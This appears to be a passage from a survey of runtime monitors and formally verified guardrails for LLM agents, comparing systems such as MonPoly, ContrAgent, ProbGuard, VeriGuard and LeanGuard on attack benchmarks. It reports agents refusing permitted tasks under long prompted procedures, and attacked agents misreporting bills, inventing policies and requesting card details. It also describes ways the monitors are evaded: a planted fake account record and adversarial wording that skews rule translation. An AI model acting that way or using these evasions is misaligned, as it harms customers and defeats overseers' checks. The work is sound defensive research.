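In plain temporal logic, "confirm" is a single fact. If the customer with the two tablets says yes to the Mastercard, the formula above would also accept a refund to any other card. First-order temporal logic adds variables, so a rule can require a confirmation for the same order *o* and payment method *m*:

$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall o, m.\;\big(\text{refund}(o,m) \Rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{confirm}(o,m)\big)$$

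The diamond means "now or at some earlier step". MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, also supports time limits, such as requiring that a confirmation occurred within the past hour.

In a study from October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues tested MonPoly's logic on recordings of agents under attack, without running any agent. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

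- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or setting

A program sorted the recorded tool calls into these kinds by keywords in the tools' names. The recordings came from AgentDojo, where the agent was GPT-4o, and from STAC, a benchmark of attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own.

| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
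|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

A false-alarm rate of 29% on harmless runs is far too high for a guardrail that blocks actions. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules only to select runs for human review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

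Most of these false alarms occur because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contains an explicit approval, so the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. AgentDojo's format makes approvals impossible because the user speaks only once, at the start. Only 6 of the 483 STAC chains contain an approval, and none of the recordings includes the time of each call.

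By contrast, in 1,039 of 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, which contain back-and-forth conversations, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. The rules might therefore work much better on a retail agent, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks with which to test how well the rules detect them.

Three monitors (MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked algorithm, and the unrelated DejaVu) flagged the same number of STAC chains, so they probably evaluate the logic correctly. The program that sorted tool calls was more fragile. It at first treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and so as an approval. Because "slack" contains "ack", 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals for whatever came next. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

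Rules distinguished attacks from harmless runs better when the recordings included the necessary history. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, lists past transactions and sends money. The harmless run pays a supplier listed in the past transactions, while the attack sends the money to an account mentioned only in an email. A rule that permits transfers only to known payees can distinguish these runs. Replacing a rule against all unapproved transfers with this one reduced the number of harmless banking runs flagged from 11 of 25 to 6, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

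An attacker can also target this history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker's account, the payee rule missed 94.0% of the attacks it had previously caught. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no new false alarms. The new rule would still fail if an attacker controlled the lookup database.

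In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to prevent it. The study can't show what the agent would have done next, because it used recorded runs, in which the agent can't respond to being stopped. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval ID and whether the source is trusted, to make better tests possible.

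### Temporal contracts

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, expresses each rule as a contract with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. The assumption might be that the shop's policy service provides valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service fails, the contract records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. This makes it easier to find out why a refund went wrong.

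Both halves are temporal formulas that ContrAgent evaluates one action at a time. Their predicates can test a call's name and arguments, the tool's result, the caller's permissions, and running counts. In one of the paper's examples, a refund needs an earlier approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent has the approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and can return the reason to the agent.

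A contract could also stop the second of the two $150 refunds by limiting the agent to one refund per conversation, but that would block a legitimate refund on another order too. The published predicates can count calls but not keep a running total of amounts, so they offer no direct way to cap what the agent pays out.

Like Agent-C, ContrAgent can't make the agent follow a rule that requires a receipt after every refund:

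$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{receipt})$$

ContrAgent treats the duty as pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent never issues the receipt. If $\mathbf{X}$ replaces $\mathbf{F}$, the receipt has to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent can reject any other action. This rule is stricter than most shops would want, but a guardrail can enforce it call by call.

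Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which checks whether agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. In the table, "permitted tasks" are those the procedure allows and the agent completed, and "forbidden tasks" are those the procedure rules out and the agent did not carry out.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash with | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
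|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of them. With a smaller Gemini model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The smaller model also completed fewer permitted tasks (68%), since a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

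The benchmark helped because it supplies each procedure as structured conditions that ContrAgent could compile. A shop would have to turn its own policy into such conditions. In recorded runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to situations that no contract covered.

In replayed AgentDojo recordings from 22 models, contracts would have cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% while blocking almost no harmless tasks. These contracts forbid actions on a target that came from a tool result, unless the target is legitimate for the task. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed agent would not have. The much lower false-alarm rate than in the MonPoly study is therefore weak evidence about which logic is better.

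The two studies also report different results on R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agent behaviour. The five general rules caught 23.6% of its unsafe records, and Kekatos and colleagues concluded that most of the rest were harmful because of what the text meant, which no check on the structure of calls could detect. ContrAgent, whose predicates can also match patterns in messages, caught 87.0%. Its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so they may fit this collection better than new cases.

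Developers can also use contracts to grade an agent's completed runs. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, GPT-4.1 reached the correct final database state in all four attempts on 52.6% of tasks. That figure fell to 46.5% when the attempts also had to follow every checked policy rule. For Claude 3.7, it fell from 59.6% to zero, almost entirely because the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids. Without that rule, it scored 59%. A single count of violations can mislead because a shop might care a great deal about a missing confirmation but not at all about a message sent alongside a tool call.

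### Estimating the chance of a violation

The monitors so far intervene only when an action breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the agent is to break one later and intervenes when the risk is too high. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, so here too the number of possible states doubles with each added fact.

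ProbGuard estimates the probabilities by counting how often the agent makes each move in the recordings. In one household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases it turned the stove on next, a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every move that is possible in principle, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

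Take a small chain for the retail agent, with invented numbers. A refund request is either unconfirmed or confirmed. From "unconfirmed", the agent gets a confirmation 80% of the time, issues the refund without asking 10% of the time, and otherwise the customer gives up. From "confirmed", the refund goes through properly 75% of the time. In the other 25%, the customer changes the items and the request becomes unconfirmed again. If $p_u$ and $p_c$ are the chances of an eventual refund without confirmation from each state, then

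$$p_u = 0.1 + 0.8\,p_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_c = 0.25\,p_u$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $p_u = 0.1 + 0.2\,p_u$, so $p_u = 0.125$ and $p_c \approx 0.031$. The probability that the agent stays safe is therefore 87.5% starting from "unconfirmed" and about 97% starting from "confirmed". ProbGuard computes such probabilities with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would intervene at the start of every refund conversation, although seven out of eight would have stayed safe without it.

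ProbGuard's driving tests show the same problem. The developers used Apollo, a self-driving system that does not run on a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, but the threshold mattered a great deal:

| Warn if the chance of staying safe is below | Advance warning | False alarms in safe runs |
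|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

Only the 30% threshold looks usable, and even at that threshold the warning came less than a second in advance in three of the seven scenarios. The setting that gave the earliest warnings also raised an alarm in every safe run.

The household tests used GPT-4o mini as the agent. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, naming the rule at risk so the agent could reconsider.

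| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but at least 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe act nor a finished task. Warning the agent was safer than stopping it at the 50% threshold, and it let the agent finish more tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite the resulting 65% drop in unsafe behaviour as evidence for run-time monitoring, but the agent also failed to finish about one in five of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

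ProbGuard can bound the error in its estimates only with enough recordings. Its developers used 30 for each scenario or household task. They calculate that the household agent needs between 530 and 100,000 recordings, depending on the task, to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The driving system needs between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker form of guarantee. The reported results therefore have no such bound.

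A Markov chain assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, so more recordings would not fix a badly chosen set of facts. If the retail Markov chain records that the customer has confirmed something but not which payment method, it will assign the same risk to a refund to the gift card as to a refund to the Mastercard. The estimates also describe the agent in the recordings, so a shop that switches to another model would have to collect new ones.

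### Public code

AgentProof is on GitHub under the MIT licence, together with its 18 workflows and test scripts. ContrAgent, whose code is also public, grew out of Sponsio, an open-source monitor from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three researchers work. ProbGuard is open source and comes with its learned models and a LangChain integration. MonPoly is available as a packaged program, and Kekatos and colleagues ran it unmodified. They name a public repository for their own scripts and rules but describe these as still to be released.

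## Policies with machine-checked proofs

Agent-C sends its solver a new formula at every tool call. A developer can instead do the proving before deployment, by writing the policy as a program and having a machine check a proof that the program meets its specification. The program then runs on every call as ordinary code.

The run-time check is then simple. For the refund rule, the program looks up an order and compares payment methods, so it never has to search and can't return "unknown". But a compiled policy is less flexible because it only accepts or rejects the proposed call, whereas Agent-C's solver can analyze steps the agent hasn't taken yet and MENTOR's can search for arguments that the rules would permit.

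The proof also has to be about the program that runs. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Amazon's developers proved properties of a Lean model of their policy engine, but the production engine is a separate Rust program. They run both on random inputs and compare the answers. Deploying the Lean code itself would replace this testing with proof, according to the paper. Developing the model and its proofs still exposed four bugs in the policy validator.

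### A contract for the refund rule

A specification for a small program often takes the form of a contract. *Preconditions* say what must be true before the program runs, and *postconditions* say what it must guarantee afterwards. Computer scientists write this as a Hoare triple:

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

If program $p$ starts in a state where $C_{\text{pre}}$ is true, it ends in one where $C_{\text{post}}$ is true. Here is a refund policy in Python with a postcondition in the notation of Nagini, a verifier for Python programs:

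```python
def may_refund(method: int, original: int, gift_card: bool,
               on_account: bool, damaged: bool) -> bool:
    Ensures(Result() == (method == original or
                         (gift_card and on_account)))
    if damaged:
        return gift_card
    return method == original or (gift_card and on_account)
```

The `Ensures` line states the refund rule. The code below it has a special case for damaged goods that doesn't check who owns the gift card.

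A verifier checks each path through the program for inputs that break the postcondition. On the path for damaged goods, it finds gift cards that were not used to pay for the order and aren't on the customer's account. For these, the program returns "true" where the contract requires "false". Tests that cover only returns of undamaged goods would all pass. Once the developer deletes the special case, the verifier can prove that the program meets the contract for all inputs.

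The contract has to cover refusals as well as approvals. If it required only that every approved refund go to a permitted payment method, a program that refused all refunds would satisfy it.

### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a language model to write both the policy program and its contract. The developer supplies a request in English and a description of the agent. VeriGuard then works in four steps:

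1. The model drafts a Python function that allows or denies an action, a list of the arguments it needs, and a set of logical constraints.
2. The model looks for ambiguities, contradictions and hidden assumptions, and asks the user about them. For the refund rule, it might ask whether a card that the customer has since deleted still counts as the original payment method.
3. The model writes tests and corrects the function until it passes them.
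4. The model turns the constraints into preconditions and postconditions, and Nagini tries to prove that the function meets them. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

If no user is available in the clarifying step, the model answers its own questions with the most plausible interpretation. When a proof fails, the model may also change the constraints instead of the function, so the process could reach a proof by weakening them. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as sound as the constraints, which a person has to check.

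The finished function runs before each of the agent's actions. But the agent's data may be unstructured text, so a language model reads it and fills in the function's arguments. The proof doesn't cover this step. In an example from VeriGuard's prompts, a user asks an agent to email somebody and gives only a name, but the extracted arguments contain an address that appears nowhere in the text. A proved rule against emailing outsiders would then be checking an address the model had guessed.

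Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on ASB, a benchmark with ten agents and four types of attack, and compared ways of responding to a violation. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
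| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The last option combined the advantages of both. VeriGuard also stopped every attack on agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, as did a plain language-model judge with the same information. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, by 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points depending on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, agents completed 40.2% of tasks with the judge, slightly more than with VeriGuard when it only blocked actions. Much of VeriGuard's advantage may therefore come from how it responds to violations rather than from the proved code.

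The benchmark also can't show what the proof adds. When Miculicich and colleagues switched on VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the first draft of the policy reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and clarification and testing reduced it to zero, which left no attacks for the verifier to prevent. The headline result therefore doesn't depend on formal verification. This isn't evidence against the proof, since a proof is most useful for inputs that no benchmark includes.

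On the hospital benchmark that Xiang and colleagues used for GuardAgent, VeriGuard classified every request correctly. On their web benchmark, with GPT-4o, it caught 99% of violations, but about one in eleven of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. The paper includes the prompts but no link to a code repository, so a developer would have to rebuild VeriGuard to use it.

### How LeanGuard decides

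LeanGuard, the guardrail that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, does not rely on the agent's model for facts. The model proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes rules, proofs or approval records. An adapter program validates the call's arguments and reads the facts the policy needs from the shop's database, so text planted in a tool result is never treated as a fact.

The policy has three kinds of rule. A *permit* places the call in an authorised class, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* blocks the call outright. For a policy $P$ and a context $c$, which contains the proposed call, the facts and the history, the decision is

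$$D_P(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}_P(c)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply. LeanGuard allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no rule ran into an error.

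The last condition closes the gap in the Datalog rules, which could allow a refund on a flagged order when the fraud system was down. LeanGuard distinguishes an order that isn't flagged from one whose status couldn't be checked, and denies the refund in the second case.

For the customer with the two tablets, the main retail requirements would give these verdicts:

| Requirement | Refund to the Mastercard | Refund to the gift card | The same, after a new yes |
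|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has authenticated and owns the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has read the order's status, and the order has arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The payment method is a permitted one | No | Yes | Yes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact refund | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Decision** | **Deny** | **Deny** | **Allow** |

LeanGuard also ties the customer's confirmation to the state of the records when it was given. If the order later changes, for example because the customer returns the tablet through another chat, the confirmation no longer counts.

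LeanGuard records a reservation for each allowed call before it runs. If the payment system never replies to a refund request, the reservation stays in place, so a second attempt at the same refund fails and the shop doesn't pay twice.

### The theorem about the evaluator

Rules about the sequence of events use three operators that look back over the history. *Previous* requires the preceding relevant event to meet a condition, *once* requires that a matching event occurred earlier, and *since* requires that a condition has held continuously after some earlier event. A developer can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same order or customer.

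To prove that the program evaluates these operators correctly, Sankar and colleagues needed a definition of "correctly" that was independent of the program. They took it from LeanLTL, which Vin, Miller and Fremont (2025), in *LeanLTL*, describe as a general Lean library for temporal logic. Its operators look forward along a trace, so LeanGuard presents the history backwards, with the newest event first. A refund conversation might look like this:

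$$\text{confirm} \;\to\; \text{read order} \;\to\; \text{find customer} \;\to\; \text{(empty)}$$

Each next step in this trace is earlier in time, so "once" becomes "eventually", "previous" becomes "next", and "*p* since *q*" becomes "*p* until *q*". The rule that the agent must have looked up the customer is true here because "find customer" eventually appears.

The central theorem is that, for every formula in the policy language and every possible history, the program returns "true" exactly when the reversed trace satisfies the LeanLTL version of the formula. Further theorems extend this to the whole decision $D_P$, including the error condition. If the program had an off-by-one mistake in "since", such as skipping the newest event, its result would differ from the definition on some history and the proof would fail. A developer who later writes a new retail rule gets this guarantee without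 having to write a proof.

Lean lets developers write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill in the proof later. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a Lean-checked design for protecting agents' long-term memory, points out that Lean responds to an omitted proof with only a warning. Developers therefore need to print the axioms that each theorem depends on to find omissions. LeanGuard includes a script that does this and rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry` or a non-standard axiom.

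*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the same technique to the interpreter that runs an agent's program and calls the language model. Its Lean theorems about where information can flow hold for every agent written in the paper's language.

### What LeanGuard prevented, and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues ran 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, such as calls made before they had identified the customer. These occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. The true number is probably higher, because replaying the conversations can't establish whether the customer consented. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has allowed.

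LeanGuard's effect on task completion depends on what the agent learns from a denial. When LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run, task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and added a hint, task completion was 70.9%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Hints also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents less often repeated a call LeanGuard had just denied.

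Retail results were worse than the averages. With hints, the share of tasks completed rose by about 2.5 percentage points in both airline and telecom but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail. In another test on one model, with four runs per task, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is a rule that limits how often an agent may modify an order. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and accounted for 158 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

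The effects were much larger in both directions on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its direct attacks come in the user's message, and its indirect attacks come in material the agent reads.

| | No guardrail | LeanGuard with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

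The DTap policy requires an explicit grant for everything a call would do. In these experiments, the agents had grants to read the customer's own records and public data, but none to change anything. LeanGuard therefore stopped harmless bookings and trades along with harmful ones, and no agent completed any harmless task in travel, finance or law. Half of the lost tasks were medical tasks where the agent wasn't allowed to register the patient.

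Harmless telecom tasks rarely require changing a record, so LeanGuard did not reduce how many of them agents completed. Agents completed 75.1% without it and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A shop could expect a similar result from an agent that only answers questions about orders, but not from one that issues refunds.

A much simpler program that refused every change would probably have scored about the same, so these figures are weak evidence of how well LeanGuard separates good changes from bad ones. Sankar and colleagues call the zero attack rates in travel, finance and law an upper bound on the protection. The rates also exclude conversations the benchmark could not score, 1,832 with LeanGuard and 1,336 without it.

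### Searching for a permitted call

Because the policy is a Lean program, Lean can also search for a version of a denied call that the policy would allow. The search tests up to 32 changes to the arguments, in order of preference. For each, it tries to prove that the change preserves the user's intent, as the policy's author defined it, and that LeanGuard would allow the new call. MENTOR also suggests corrected arguments, but this search returns each suggestion with a proof that Lean has checked.

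Sankar and colleagues replayed all 1,613 policy denials from the τ²-Bench runs. Changing the tool call's arguments could fix only 252. In the rest, the agent had used a tool that wasn't its own, skipped an earlier step, lacked the customer's approval, or tried something already done or not allowed at all. The search found a proved fix for 88 of the 252. It did best on refunds to the wrong payment method, fixing 64 of 65 denied returns by refunding the original payment method.

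For the tablets, that means replacing the Mastercard with the gift card. LeanGuard would still have to check the new call, and the customer, who agreed only to the Mastercard, would have to approve the change.

The search ran only after the conversations had ended, and LeanGuard can't yet call it while an agent is working. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later found the same fix by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those. In the other 66 cases, it completed the task in 7. This suggests that the fixes were good, though agents that find their own fixes may be better at the tasks anyway. Nobody has tested whether an agent does better when it receives the search's fixes.

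### The Lean-Agent Protocol

LeanGuard proves general theorems in advance and then only evaluates rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a design for financial firms that would require a separate Lean proof for every action. Compliance officers write limits in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic AI, translates them into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the guardrail forms the conjecture that the trade respects the limits, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove it.

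The code and a demonstration are public, but the paper reports no experiments with the design. Its claim that a check takes about 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, in which a Lean program evaluated access requests. Evaluating such requests is closer to what LeanGuard does than to proving a new conjecture.

Rashie and Rashi identify the translation as the main weakness. An attacker might word a text so that Aristotle maps a restricted action to the symbol for a permitted one, and Lean would then produce a valid proof that the action is allowed. They propose to defend against this with a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which people compare the system's verdicts with their own before it can block anything.

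### Errors that the proofs don't cover

A policy can have a valid proof and still misstate what the shop wants. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), another design with a safety theorem, explicitly assumes that intent has been translated faithfully into formal terms, because researchers have not solved that problem in general. In LeanGuard's τ²-Bench runs, a language model compared the agents' actions with the original English policy and flagged 88 guarded conversations, even though the Lean policy had allowed every call in them. Some of the flags were wrong. For example, the model objected to roaming activations without knowing that the customer's line was abroad. Others concerned rules that the Lean policy left out, such as collecting all the items a customer wants to exchange before making the exchange.

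The adapter can undermine a correct policy by supplying a false fact. Suppose it reads the *last* payment method on an order, as Agent-C's comparison function does, and the customer has changed the method since paying. LeanGuard would then compare the refund with the wrong card and approve it, in accordance with its theorem. Failing closed helps only when the adapter detects a problem. In 72 cases on τ²-Bench, a fault in the adapter's price handling stopped a call, but a plausible wrong price would have gone undetected.

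Some attacks can succeed without a forbidden call. In 289 DTap conversations, the attack succeeded even though LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything, and in 158 of those it allowed no calls at all. The agents did the harm in their replies by misreporting a bill, inventing a company policy, or asking for passport or card details under a false pretext.

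## How the systems compare on the same tasks

Most results so far come from different tasks, agents and attacks, so nobody can use them to rank the guardrails. The table instead compares how the main systems work.

| System | How it decides | When it checks | Rules about order | What a proof covers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Classifier and language-model judge | Each message, tool result and action | If the judge notices | Nothing | Open source, in production at Meta |
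| NeMo Guardrails | Scripts, patterns and models | Inputs, retrieved text, tool calls, outputs | If the developer scripts them | Nothing | Open source, version 0.22.0 in May 2026 |
| DynaGuard | Language model that reads the policy | The conversation so far | If the model notices | Nothing | Research model |
| AgentSpec | Written rules | Before each action | If a rule's code searches the trace | Nothing | Research prototype, tested by several other groups |
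| Microsoft's toolkit | Written rules and an intent classifier | Before each action | With extra code | Nothing | Open source, still changing |
| Progent | Written rules | Before each call | No | An automatic policy change allows no new calls | Research prototype |
| Agent-C | SMT solver | Before each call | Yes | Runs that end without an error obey the rules (on paper) | Public repository |
| MENTOR | Precomputed graph and SMT solver | Before each call | Yes | A search finds calls that make a violation unavoidable | Research prototype |
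| AgentProof | Model checker | Before deployment | Yes | No path through the workflow breaks a rule | MIT licence |
| VeriGuard | Generated Python function | Before each action | Partly | The function meets its contract | No repository linked |
| LeanGuard | Compiled Lean rules | Before each call | Yes | The program evaluates every rule as defined | Research prototype |

Apart from Amazon's Cedar, the products that large companies maintain have no proofs, and the systems with proofs are research code. Public code isn't always licensed for reuse, so developers should check the licence in each repository.

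### Agent-C against AgentSpec and DynaGuard

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* compares Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and an unguarded agent on the same τ-bench tasks. The comparison uses 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with ordinary customers, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each domain that Agent-C's developers wrote. In the adversarial tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order.

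*Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the policy. Across three open-weight Qwen3 models, it averaged 37.79% without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. These averages include the adversarial tasks. On the ordinary tasks alone, the published tables give about 32%, 74%, 81% and 100%.

*Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while also obeying the policy:

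| | Retail, 32B model | Retail, 14B | Retail, 8B | Airline, 32B | Airline, 14B | Airline, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 25.5% | 17.5% | 11.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| DynaGuard | 9.6% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 17.0% | 24.0% | 16.8% |
| AgentSpec | 37.4% | 32.0% | 29.4% | 38.7% | 34.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent-C | 53.3% | 52.8% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

Compared with no guardrail, DynaGuard made agents obey the policy more often on retail tasks but complete fewer of them properly. Agent-C clearly outperformed AgentSpec on retail tasks. On airline tasks, the two were close with the larger models, and AgentSpec did slightly better with the largest.

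AgentSpec also prevented most of the harm. In the adversarial retail tasks, agents carried out the forbidden request in at most 2% of runs with AgentSpec, 12% to 20% with DynaGuard and none with Agent-C. In the adversarial airline tasks, however, the smallest model carried out the forbidden request in 14% of runs with AgentSpec.

Utility gains were smaller with closed models. Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's utility from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline, which is less than one extra airline task out of 50. GPT-5's utility rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in airline. (The paper's abstract gives Claude's overall utility as 71.8% without Agent-C and 75.2% with it, but weighting the two domains by their number of tasks gives 66.1% and 69.3%.) Without Agent-C, Claude carried out a dishonest customer's forbidden request in 5 of the 17 adversarial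 retail tasks, and Agent-C prevented all five.

Agent-C's developers did not run AgentSpec or DynaGuard with the closed models, saying that neither can guarantee conformance. That is a weak reason, because a developer choosing between guardrails for a strong model would want to know how much the guardrails differ in practice.

### Who wrote the rules, and which rules kept score

Agent-C's developers wrote the rules for both Agent-C and AgentSpec. They report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on flight cancellations or to ensure that agents authenticated customers first. But AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions that can search the trace, so a developer can write an authentication rule for it. Some of the gap between 82% and 100% may therefore come from the rules rather than from AgentSpec itself. DynaGuard received the original policy in English, so the policy didn't have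 to be translated into rules.

A larger problem is that the paper's evaluation section doesn't state which version of the policy is used to score finished traces for conformance. If the scoring uses the rules that Agent-C enforces, a score of 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that its solver rejects. Such a score would confirm that the software works, but it couldn't reveal a mistake in the rules, such as the text match that accepts anybody's gift card.

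The same choice could make the unguarded agents look worse than they were. If an agent asked for confirmation and received a clear yes, but didn't call the tool that records the answer, it would break the formal rule but not the English policy.

### Soteria and a second comparison

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports another comparison on τ²-Bench. The paper's own system, also called Soteria, has a language model write a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan lists the steps, the tool calls and the conditions for each branch. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the agent can't get stuck, and that every path through the plan obeys the policy.

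In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking checks how old the booking is but not whether the customer has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. During the task, a monitor also checks each call against the same rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can look up the remaining steps of the plan instead of guessing what to do next. In conversations, Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer, so the developer doesn't have to specify the workflow in advance.

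The table gives the share of retail tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. ABC (Agent Behavioral Contracts) is another run-time monitor.

| | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 20.2% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 46.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails with a model as judge | 18.4% | 28.1% | 23.7% | 38.6% |
| AgentSpec | 19.3% | 32.5% | 29.8% | 37.7% |
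| ABC | 15.8% | 38.6% | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Soteria | 35.1% | 45.6% | 56.1% | 90.4% |

The three existing guardrails lowered this figure in 11 of 12 cases. AgentSpec had raised it in the Agent-C study, and the difference probably has to do with how often the agents broke rules in the first place. The small Qwen3 models in that study obeyed the retail policy in only 23% to 38% of ordinary runs, so there were many violations for blocking to prevent. The agents here already obeyed the retail rules in 86% to 90% of tasks without a guardrail.

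Soteria's lead is large but hard to interpret. Unguarded Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of the retail tasks, even with violations ignored. In the FORGE tests, three comparable models averaged 86.3% on retail tasks from the same benchmark, also without a guardrail. In the Soteria tests, He and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort and had each one also play the customer, and in 23 tasks Opus gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Much of the rise to 90.4% may therefore be due to an unusually low starting point.

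The rules also favour Soteria, because He and colleagues wrote them, translated them for AgentSpec, and used them to score every system. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones. One airline rule requires the agent to call a particular tool to check whether any flights have already been flown before it cancels a booking. An agent that worked this out from the flight dates would still count as breaking the rule.

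Agents guarded by AgentSpec followed the rules in 85% to 91% of the retail tasks. The rules forbid specific calls, so a complete translation into AgentSpec should have blocked every violation. Either AgentSpec couldn't express some of the rules or the translation missed something. He et al. describe three failures in detail, but all three involve unguarded agents.

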